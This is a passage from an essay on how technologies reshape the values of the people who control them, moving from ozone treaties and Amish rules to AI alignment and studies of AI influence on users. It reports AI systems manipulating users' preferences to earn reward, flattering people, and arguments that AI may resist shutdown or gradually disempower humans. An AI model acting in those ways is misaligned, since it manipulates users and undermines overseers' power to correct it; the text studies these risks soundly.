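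In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The signatories made the treaty easy to tighten. After expert panels reported on the science and possible substitutes, the parties could lower the limits. Such decisions bind every party, normally after six months, under a clause reprinted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. In London in 1990, the parties replaced the original targets with a complete phase-out by 2000, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, and poorer countries that joined got help with the cost. In GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, the political scientist Frank Biermann calls these the stick and the carrot,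 and says it is still unclear which worked better.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* gives the results:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parties to the treaty | 198 |
| Ozone-depleting substances phased out | 99%, or about 1.8 million tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each destroys |
| Paid into the fund for developing countries by May 2023 | Nearly $5.1 billion |
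| Expected return of ozone to its 1980 level, most of the world | About 2040 |
| The same, Arctic | About 2045 |
| The same, Antarctic | About 2066 |

Governments made these decisions, but DuPont had a great deal of influence. It had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs in the mid-1970s, and for years it resisted regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that it changed sides in 1986 partly because CFCs were no longer very profitable. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would pay that only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont's scientists had also calculated that growing production would seriously deplete the ozone layer. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010) calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for the producers, and contrasts it with the delayed phase-out of methyl bromide,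 a pesticide. American strawberry growers, who had no substitute they liked as well, were still getting exemptions a decade after the pesticide was supposed to be gone.

The purpose stayed fixed, because people wanted cold food both before and after the treaty. Refrigerators had changed how families shopped and ate, but no government asked anyone to give one up. CFCs had not impaired anyone's judgment, although manufacturers spent years trying to discredit the science. Governments could withdraw the chemicals at a bearable cost, but they could not remove the chlorine already in the air, which explains the long wait in the table. Foresight was the condition that failed, and it failed more than once. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties had to add those to the treaty in 2016.

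The parties to the treaty have to keep making corrections. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty also exempts substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that this exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Those leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to ten years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Discoveries like these depend on instruments, and the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring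 network shrinks* (2026).

### The Amish and the telephone

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, review technologies one at a time. Each church district of a few dozen families has its own, mostly unwritten rules, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. When someone starts using a new device, the others may watch its effects for months or years before the district accepts or forbids it.

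Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. *Holding the Line* (1996), by the communication scholar Diane Zimmerman Umble, describes how church leaders forbade home telephones in about 1910, partly because of gossip on shared lines and partly because they thought calls would replace visits. The ban contributed to a split in which roughly a fifth of the members left. In the 1930s several families asked to share a telephone so that they could call a doctor, and the leaders allowed one outside the house. Wooden telephone booths at the ends of lanes became common, and families can use them to call the vet without having incoming calls interrupt dinner.

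The Lancaster Amish bargained over milk in a similar way. In the 1960s dairies wanted farmers to keep milk in refrigerated tanks with electric stirrers, and to let lorries collect it on Sundays. The bishops accepted tanks that ran on diesel engines and batteries, but refused Sunday collections.

The Amish can give up a device because they rule on it before their district depends on it. They can also see what cars and televisions have done to their neighbours, while the rest of the world has no such example to learn from. They still rely on those neighbours to drive them to hospital and maintain the telephone lines. They judge a device mainly by what it does to family and church, which they valued long before the telephone existed. Even so, they now take furniture orders on telephones first used to reach the doctor, and some Amish builders carry mobile phones.

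It is less clear that the people in control are undiminished. Amish bishops and ministers, all men, lead the discussion. A baptised member who defies the rules may lose the company of her family, and she would have few qualifications if she left, because most Amish children leave school at about 14. Technology has also partly shaped the members' standards, because a district has to be small enough for people to reach one another's houses by horse and buggy. This does not mean that they judge technologies badly, but their judgement is not independent of technology.

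### Two ways to steer a design

The Amish mostly review devices that other people designed, whereas in value sensitive design, designers do a similar review as they work. Batya Friedman, an American information scientist, and her colleagues have developed this approach since the early 1990s. Designers ask whom a device will affect, including people who will never use it, and which of their values are at stake. They also study how people behave with the device and change its features accordingly. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, recommend doing this early, when designers can still decide not to build the device.

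Friedman, Daniel Howe and Edward Felten applied the method to cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer and can use to recognise her later. They compared browsers from 1995 to 1999 with the requirements of informed consent, which include understanding what one is agreeing to and being able to refuse. The browsers had improved, but they still accepted cookies by default and explained little about what cookies could do. In 2002 the team described a modified version of the Mozilla browser with a panel that listed cookies as they arrived and let users learn about them or delete them. During the work, the team also added to its idea of consent a requirement that asking for it should not distract people too much. The team had worked out how a browser could better protect informed consent, but it could not make companies adopt the design, and the panel never became a standard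 feature of the main browsers.

Constructive technology assessment began in the Netherlands in the 1980s. Earlier assessors had mostly given legislators forecasts of technologies' effects. Arie Rip, Johan Schot and other Dutch scholars wanted developers to hear from users, critics and regulators early enough to change the product.

Valesca Retèl and colleagues (2009) used the method when Dutch hospitals introduced MammaPrint, a test that measures the activity of 70 genes in a breast tumour to estimate the risk that the cancer will spread. They surveyed staff at 15 hospitals before and after the test arrived, questioned patients, and wrote scenarios of how its use might develop. Pathology departments had to change how they handled tissue because the test required fresh samples. Women whose result showed a high risk were more distressed, even when the usual signs indicated a low risk. In the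 accompanying clinical study of 427 women, doctors would have advised drug treatment after surgery for about 48% under the national guidelines alone, but did so for about 62% when they also had the test result. Many doctors had hoped such a test would spare women unnecessary treatment. In 2018 the Dutch authority on health insurance decided not to include the test in basic cover because it was not convinced of the benefit.

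The project revealed several effects that nobody could have identified by examining the test alone, and it did so while the authorities could still refuse to pay for the test. It influenced the test's design less than the word "constructive" suggests.

### Judging by standards that have changed

Critics can accept all these cases and reply that people judge a technology by standards it has already altered. A thermostat that reset its own dial to match the room's temperature would never register an error, however cold the room became. Traffic engineers in the mid-twentieth century did something similar. They constantly observed and adjusted, as corrective control requires, but they judged a street by how many vehicles could pass through it in an hour. By that standard, a street could improve even if children could no longer play there.

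A changed standard can also be a better one. Before 1846 people admired surgeons who could amputate a leg in under three minutes, and accepted that patients would scream. Anaesthetics changed what patients expected of an operation, and nobody wants the old standard back. So besides showing that a technology has changed people's standards, the critics have to show that the change favours the technology and that people would reject the change if they understood how it came about. Gabriel and Ghazavi add that a whole society may be in moral error. They cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks that some institutions and social practices make such errors less likely.

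The reply has little force when people can measure the harm in a way that the technology hasn't affected. On 17 October 2026, scientists measured 105 Dobson units of ozone above the South Pole, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone about one millimetre thick. That reading didn't depend on how they felt about air conditioners. Scientists can also separate the effects of chemicals from those of the weather. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, reported that the 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusually strong winds around Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. People still had to agree that skin cancer is bad, but they thought so long before anyone invented CFCs.

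There is no such instrument for privacy, whose meaning shifted as people argued over cameras and Google Glass. Researchers can count how many companies receive data about a website visitor, but whether that is too many depends on what she thinks she is entitled to keep to herself. Asking her doesn't settle this, because her answer can depend on how she is asked. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues tested different cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, and found that the share who agreed depended heavily on the notice's design. When visitors had to tick a box for each use of their data, hardly any allowed tracking by other companies. A website that wants evidence that its visitors don't mind being tracked can therefore usually get it by choosing a suitable notice.

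Recording what people want before they adopt a technology would help them see later whether their views have changed. A town about to install street cameras could ask its residents to list what they would consider an abuse, and show them the list again ten years later. Those who had changed their minds might have good reasons.

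## Aligning AI with people whom it changes, 2020–2026

Companies that build AI systems already record what people want by collecting their choices and ratings, and they train their systems to satisfy those wants. They do this for alignment, the task of making an AI system act on people's intentions or values. Researchers in the field have mostly asked whether the record is accurate, and fewer have asked whether a system that acts on it will change the people it describes.

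### A purpose that stays put

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earn a higher numerical score, or reward. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a program that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners this way. Its designers rewarded it for points, so it went round in circles, hitting obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. Wiener had warned about machines that follow instructions literally. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race both before and after the experiment.

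Researchers have several ways to avoid having to write out the purpose by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes how people behave and infers what they are trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second program rates highly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to stay uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

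These methods are technically very different, but *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that they all assume a single objective can represent what people prefer, and that its authority does not change over time. That is, the researchers developing these methods take a fixed purpose for granted, and work on foreseeable effects and the power to withdraw.

Gabriel and Ghazavi's chapter brought the older debate about technology and values into this field. They draw on Winner and Heidegger to argue that no large-scale technology is neutral, because each makes some outcomes more likely and rules others out. Engineers therefore share responsibility for the world they help to make. They also object to the three usual proposals for what AI should align with, people's instructions, intentions and preferences, because all three can be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

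Gabriel and Ghazavi add that most alignment research has been about one person and one machine, whereas a widely used system affects many people who disagree. Surveying everyone doesn't settle the matter. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an emergency. Most wanted to save more lives, but people in poorer countries also tended to favour those of higher status, which is hard to justify. Gabriel and Ghazavi hope that people with different moral outlooks can agree on some common principles.

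Their argument against neutrality shows that designers are responsible for what they make, but not that users' purposes change, since a new kind of hammer also makes some outcomes more likely. They mostly discuss disagreement between people, and say little about a person who disagrees with her earlier self.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Recommendation systems make that second kind of disagreement common. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to such shifts is to retrain the system on newer data, and the paper examines where repeated retraining leads.

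This example uses the same algebra as one of theirs. Suppose the users of a video service want to watch an average of 10 minutes of true crime a day. If the service predicts θ minutes and recommends videos to match, their average taste becomes 10 + 0.5θ minutes. The service first predicts 10 minutes, then after each round it measures the new average and uses it as the next prediction.

| Round | Prediction (θ) | Taste once the service acts on it | Error |
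|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |

The error halves with each retraining, and the prediction settles where it equals the taste it produces, so θ = 10 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. It matches people's taste exactly, but the service created half of that taste. An engineer who checked only accuracy would see the system improve steadily until it was perfect.

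The result depends on how strongly people respond. If each predicted minute added 0.9 minutes to their taste instead of 0.5, retraining would settle at 100 minutes. If it added a full minute, the taste would rise by 10 minutes every round and never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough and the measure of error is suitably well behaved, and that it may fail to converge otherwise.

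The people in this model have no memory, because the same prediction always produces the same taste. If the service stopped recommending true crime, their taste would immediately return to 10, so stopping would completely undo the effect of the recommendations. Real people may behave more like the parents in Haifa, who kept arriving late after the fine was removed.

A stable prediction is also not always the best one for the predictor. Suppose half of a shop's customers have a 60% chance of buying something and the other half a 40% chance. For every 10 points by which the shop's prediction differs from 50%, the true chance moves 3 points in the same direction. Retraining then settles at about 64% and 36%, and both figures are correct. But the shop would get the lowest average squared error by predicting 75% and 25%. The true chances would then be 67.5% and 32.5%, so each prediction would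 be off by 7.5 points. The average squared error would still be lower, because people who have nearly made up their minds are easier to predict than people who are wavering.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable predictions can be far from the best ones for whoever makes them, and develop methods for finding the best ones directly. In the example, such a method would push the customers further apart than retraining does. Both standards measure only the shop's errors, not whether the customers are glad to have changed.

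### Eight targets for an assistant

Asking that question requires a model in which people judge the outcome and the system can change how they judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides one. In the standard model of a learning system, known as a Markov decision process, the system acts, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed formula scores each step. In the paper's model, the formula depends on the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state of mind.

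In their main example, a system can make a man called Bob believe in conspiracy theories by exposing him to them. Bob currently scores each exposure at −100, but would score it at +100 once he became a believer. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead by the third. If it plans at least three steps ahead, it gets the highest total by converting him.

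We may feel that only the original Bob's opinion should count. But suppose the boy in MacIntyre's example had disliked chess before an adult taught him to love it. The numbers could be exactly the same, and most people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone cannot always show which influence is legitimate. They compare eight targets that a designer might choose, and each has a cost:

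| Target | What the system aims for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfy the person at each moment, as she then is | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Satisfy the person she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Satisfy the person she was at the start | It can hold her to old wishes, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Satisfy the people she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her to improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
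| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfy her at each moment without altering how her preferences develop | Often the only permissible course is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Satisfy her now and ignore the future | The system is less capable, and may still manipulate her in a single step |
| Privileged reward | Satisfy one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
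| ParetoUD | Act only in ways that every version of her rates at least as highly as inaction | The versions may agree on nothing |

Some of these targets resemble methods already in use. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished answers resembles optimising final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots flatter people, since flattery can win a favourable judgement.

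A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change their later ones, even though this target sounds safest because it ignores later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he then hates it. The assistant keeps him at it because it still serves the ambition he had before he tried.

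Designers also cannot solve the problem by choosing how far ahead the system plans. A system with a short horizon gains nothing from slow persuasion, but it will recommend clickbait, which attracts attention at first and later erodes trust. A system with a longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, but it can also gain from slow persuasion.

These toy examples show that each target can go wrong, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows exactly what people want and how that will change. As they point out, this makes the result more troubling, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information.

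Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence is also hard to apply to a whole society. They compare how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. For one user of one chatbot, researchers could estimate this from similar people who do not use it. But once a whole society has adopted AI, everyone's friends, teachers and employers use it too, so there is no unaffected group left for comparison. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

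### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept most of this analysis but think that adopting the last target would be giving up too easily. Doing nothing always meets that target, so an assistant that follows it may end up doing nothing. They propose instead that designers should expect AI to influence people and should set limits on how it does so.

Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, starts from three claims about preferences. Preferences have layers, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. They change with age, circumstances and a person's own choices. And people partly construct them by interacting with tools, with other people and even with the questions researchers ask. The aim is to improve people's well-being within five constraints:

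- Inner coherence: the system should not set a person's layers of preference against one another, for example by serving her urges at the expense of her values.
- Reflective endorsement: she should be able to look back on what happened and approve of it.
- Bounded influence: the system may shift her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
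- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The fourth constraint, that a system must not spread errors, helps with the case of Bob. The system could teach him chess but not convert him to conspiracy theories, which are mostly false. The second constraint is weaker on its own, because someone the system has won over will approve of what it did. For example, the owner who came to believe that a good factory is one that makes many bottles would be satisfied with the outcome.

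The third constraint is meant to catch such cases, but its arithmetic needs work. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between a person's preferences and the baseline at each step, and require the total to stay within a budget. For the users of the video service, whose taste would have stayed at 10, the distances are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. A budget of 50 runs out in the sixth round, when their taste has almost stopped moving. A language tutor whose pupil developed a lasting love of French would also exceed the budget, because a permanent change adds to the total at every step. Kanwal and Tran also describe a second limit as applying to the speed of change, but as written it applies to the distance, so it would allow a sudden jump within that distance.

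They present the framework as a sketch and leave open how to measure a layer of preference, how large the budget should be and what baseline to use. They also concede that a limit on influence protects bad preferences as well as good ones. A person with an addiction, for example, may need a great deal of influence.

Kanwal and Tran's most practical suggestion is to separate what the system does from how its designers present it, including how it frames options and asks for feedback. Institutions can regulate the presentation without understanding the system's inner workings, which would be a form of corrective control. They add that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence, so a program that sorts photographs would need little regulation.

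### Should society adapt to AI?

Benjamin Bratton, an American philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to ask only how AI should fit people. In a talk published by Antikythera, the computation research programme he directs, he argues that alignment should run in both directions, with AI "aligning to culture's wisdom, culture to AI's disclosures". He compares AI to the telescope, which changed people's understanding of their place in the world more than it changed the world itself. Scientists likewise know about climate change largely through computer models. Bratton says different tools make different ideas possible, so people do not first form ideas and then pick up tools to act on them.

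Bratton welcomes this co-constitution. He accepts ordinary alignment as a way to make machines useful, but he thinks a machine that only resembled or obeyed people would be a waste.

The comparison with the telescope works for discoveries. If an AI system finds a proof or a new drug, people can check the result and should then change their minds. The comparison works less well for products, because a company may profit when people get used to having less privacy, whereas nobody made money each time someone accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bratton's slogan doesn't distinguish between following evidence, as people do when they adapt to a discovery, and reverse adaptation, which may be what happens when they adapt to a product.

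In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans class these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what many others know. They think people mislead themselves by picturing the models as intelligent agents. A language model summarises a vast amount of text, much as prices, in Hayek's account, summarise scattered knowledge. Both summaries leave things out and affect who gains and who loses.

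If they are right, people already have long experience of things like AI. That is only partly reassuring, since markets and bureaucracies are among the hardest human creations to control, and both change the people who use them. The classification also doesn't rule out a model being an agent. A company may use the same model to summarise documents and to carry out a long task with little supervision, and the second use raises questions that a library catalogue doesn't.

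The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to defending the tool view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factory owners, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, which would give institutions time to respond. Faster progress in AI models does not by itself refute this forecast, but it makes the forecast depend more on institutions adopting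 the models slowly.

They also doubt that training alone can make a model safe. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would put many of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work.

This argument supports corrective control well but full instrumental control poorly, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not need the latter. Electricity was a normal technology in their sense, yet it changed when people slept, what they ate and how clean they expected a house to be. Slow adoption helps only if somebody notices the harm and acts on it, which took far too long with leaded petrol.

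### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) draw a much darker conclusion from gradual change. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without them. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

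*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the changes expected in the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people would lose their jobs and then their say in decisions. Material made by AI would change how culture develops, and states would run efficiently without much democratic participation. Each change would make the others harder to resist, and eventually the process would become irreversible.

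Kulveit and colleagues describe an unusual threat to the undiminished controller. In their account, people might judge as well as ever but have nothing left to bargain with, whereas Thamus feared that people would become worse at judging.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios are still technologically deterministic. He grants that Kulveit and colleagues take society more seriously than older accounts of sudden AI takeover did. But he complains that all their feedback loops make matters worse, while history is full of loops that slow things down. He lists several mechanisms that they neglect:

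- People react to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was a bad business decision.
- Groups mobilise. Some will depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it, and those who lose from it may form a movement against it.
- Early technical and political choices are hard to reverse, as with railway gauges, so different choices lead to different futures.
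- The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

He expects serious conflict before any smooth loss of human power. He suggests that fear of very advanced AI may disrupt societies before the AI itself arrives, and calls such a disruption a social singularity.

Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to stay passive. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. But they won because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear a time when employers no longer need anyone. Jedlička's best-known example of resistance is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Parliament responded by making machine-breaking a capital offence. His mechanisms therefore make gradual disempowerment less certain,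 but they don't show that resistance would succeed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have bargaining power because they are needed, workers will do better to bargain early, while employers still need them.

### The Pope and his critics on neutrality

The Vatican launched *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, in May 2026. Much of it is about AI. Leo denies that technology is neutral because it "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance ...". He also warns against measuring everything by efficiency and seeing people as data or resources. At the launch, Rowlands (2026) said today's technologies are "not mere tools", because they carry cultures as languages do. She added that a few wealthy companies now hold powers of innovation that used to belong to states, and that the public cannot examine those companies' cultures.

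The American writer Antón Barba-Kay objects that Leo has restated the view he meant to reject. Barba-Kay says that people who call a technology neutral mean that it can do good or harm depending on what people decide, and that Leo's sentence amounts to the same claim. Leo also calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, which Barba-Kay compares to calling cocaine a valuable drug "that should be snorted with a pinch of salt". He argues that both drugs and AI alter the conditions under which people choose. L. M. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, quotes Barba-Kay at length in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* and agrees with him.

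The objection is only partly fair. Someone who thinks technology is neutral attributes values only to its user, whereas Leo also names the people who design, pay for and regulate it. A user may therefore pick up a device that already favours someone else, as Winner argued. But although Leo's sentence denies that technology is neutral, it describes only how people influence technology and leaves out how technology affects the person in control.

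Anna Su, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, makes this point more gently in The Immanent Frame's *The Pope’s love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI*. Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel, which people built out of pride, with the walls of Jerusalem, which they rebuilt as a community. Su says this presents technology as a choice made by people whose nature stays the same, and does not fully allow for AI changing them. She cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that people acquire virtues by practising them and can lose them through disuse. If AI makes decisions for people, they get less practice in prudence. She calls it "a prior question" whether they will keep the faculties they need to judge AI.

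Leo could accept Su's point without giving up his own, because Catholics believe that human nature and dignity are constant but have never believed that human character is. He would then need to say more about which habits AI puts at risk.

Sacasas goes further than Su. He calls AI an environment because people cannot step outside it the way they can put down a tool. He thinks smartphones and social media have shown that even the most vigilant users end up changed. His evidence about AI is mostly anecdotal. One reader at a company with 600,000 employees told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. His remedy is personal discipline, a training of the senses that he takes from the social critic Ivan Illich.

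If vigilance fails as completely as Sacasas says, discipline seems unlikely to do better. The Amish rely more on rules shared by the whole district than on each member's willpower. Even cocaine can be an instrument under shared rules, since surgeons still use it as a local anaesthetic inside the nose.

### Machines with goals of their own

A researcher who worries about dangerous AI may find much of this beside the point, because a powerful AI system might pursue something other than what people want even if everyone agreed and nobody's preferences ever changed. Using hammers, roads and telephones may change what people want, but these tools don't pursue goals that conflict with those of their users.

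Gabriel and Ghazavi explain why AI may be different. A learning system finds its own ways of reaching a goal, and these can surprise its designers. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily be kinder. They also report that Bostrom and Russell both argue that a system with almost any goal has reason, even without malice, to acquire resources and stay switched on, because both help it achieve that goal. People would then lose both foresight and the power to withdraw. Los Angeles cannot easily give up cars because its residents depend on them, but with AI there would be a new kind of obstacle, since the system itself could try to stop people from withdrawing.

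Co-constitution does not explain this danger, because it does not account for why a trained system would end up with one goal rather than another. It does not solve the problem either, because a society could understand perfectly how AI was changing its values and still be unable to switch off a system that resisted.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because the two problems overlap in practice. A system that learns to maximise approval has a goal of its own, and it can reach that goal by changing the people who approve. Both problems affect Carroll and colleagues' Bob at once. Russell's remedy has the same difficulty. A machine that is unsure what people want will defer to them, but this is safe only if the machine cannot also affect what they tell it.

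Even if machines had no goals except to serve their users, they would still have to decide which wishes to follow when a user's wishes change. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger.

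## Measured effects of AI on its users and makers, 2023–2026

Researchers who study real users have to find out what those users want, whereas Carroll and colleagues could decide what their invented Alice and Bob wanted. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI systems change how people judge, write, speak and work, and AI companies have started to study their own staff. Bowles tests for a change in preferences by checking whether new behaviour carries over into other situations, and his test is useful here too. In the most informative studies, researchers take the AI's answer away and look at what people do.

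### Judgements that drift towards the machine's

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) began with a task that had right answers. Participants saw a set of twelve faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. They trained an image-recognition program on the answers of 50 people, then gave the task to 50 new people, who answered for each set, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own.

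| Who judged | Share of sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Program trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the program | 49.9% |
| New group, first answers while working with it | 56.3% |
| The same, last sixth of the trials | 61.4% |
| Another group, working with people's answers instead | 51.5% |

The fourth and fifth rows include only the answers people gave before they saw the program's answer for that set, so people had learned to lean towards "sad" and were not copying the program.

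The program exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were inconsistent. When a program finds little pattern in the faces, it can still beat chance by favouring the more common answer. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, slightly more than half of which were "sad", and it called every set of faces sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same proportion of "sad", it reproduced that proportion without exaggerating it.

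The same kind of learning can help people. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points while they worked with an accurate program. When they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but both programs had influenced them equally.

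In a third experiment, people looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a group that looked at abstract patterns instead, participants' choices did not change.

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects last. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted images of tissue for a made-up medical test, and those who had worked with biased recommendations kept making the same kind of error without them. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), AI advice that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and advice that challenged the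 stereotypes reversed the pattern. Whoever sets the direction of the advice could therefore use such a system on other people, as McCormick used his moulding machines.

The people judging faces and dots had the same purpose throughout, to answer correctly. The biased programs made them less accurate without their noticing, so these experiments are evidence about whether the controller stays undiminished, not about whether purposes stay fixed.

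### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Opinions are closer to people's purposes than estimates of dots are. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions. Some of the participants wrote with an AI system that completed their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and got a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

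Afterwards, participants rated their own position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Those who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not. The difference also appeared among people who had accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI might make mistakes did little to reduce its influence. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on the study, now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

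*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas the assistant had suggested. A person who can think of good reasons on both sides of a question may reach a different view depending on which reasons she meets first. The study does not strictly establish causation, and its findings apply mainly to assistants that take sides.

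An AI assistant can change how a writer comes across even when nobody has set it to take sides. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which had been written with AI. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more socially privileged. Writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. The researchers then trained programs on these data that reduced the distortions writers objected to, but writers accepted their output less often.

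This is a problem for anyone who hopes to align AI with what people want, because the writers wanted two incompatible things. A company can either learn from what users accept and keep the distortion, or learn from what they object to and lose some customers. Flattery presents the same choice. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, but also made them trust the AI more and prefer it.

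Participants' answers shifted by half a point on a questionnaire minutes after they wrote an essay, which doesn't show a lasting change of mind. People who argue for a position often move towards it temporarily, and nobody asked these participants again a year later. But using the same assistant every working day could renew the shift before it fades.

### Words that people pick up

Speech is a better place to look for longer-term effects, because people leave recordings of it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied it in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended to April 2026. To find words that ChatGPT favours, they asked several GPT models to polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and noted which words the models added most. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then searched 824,634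 podcast episodes, which they had screened to leave only unscripted conversation.

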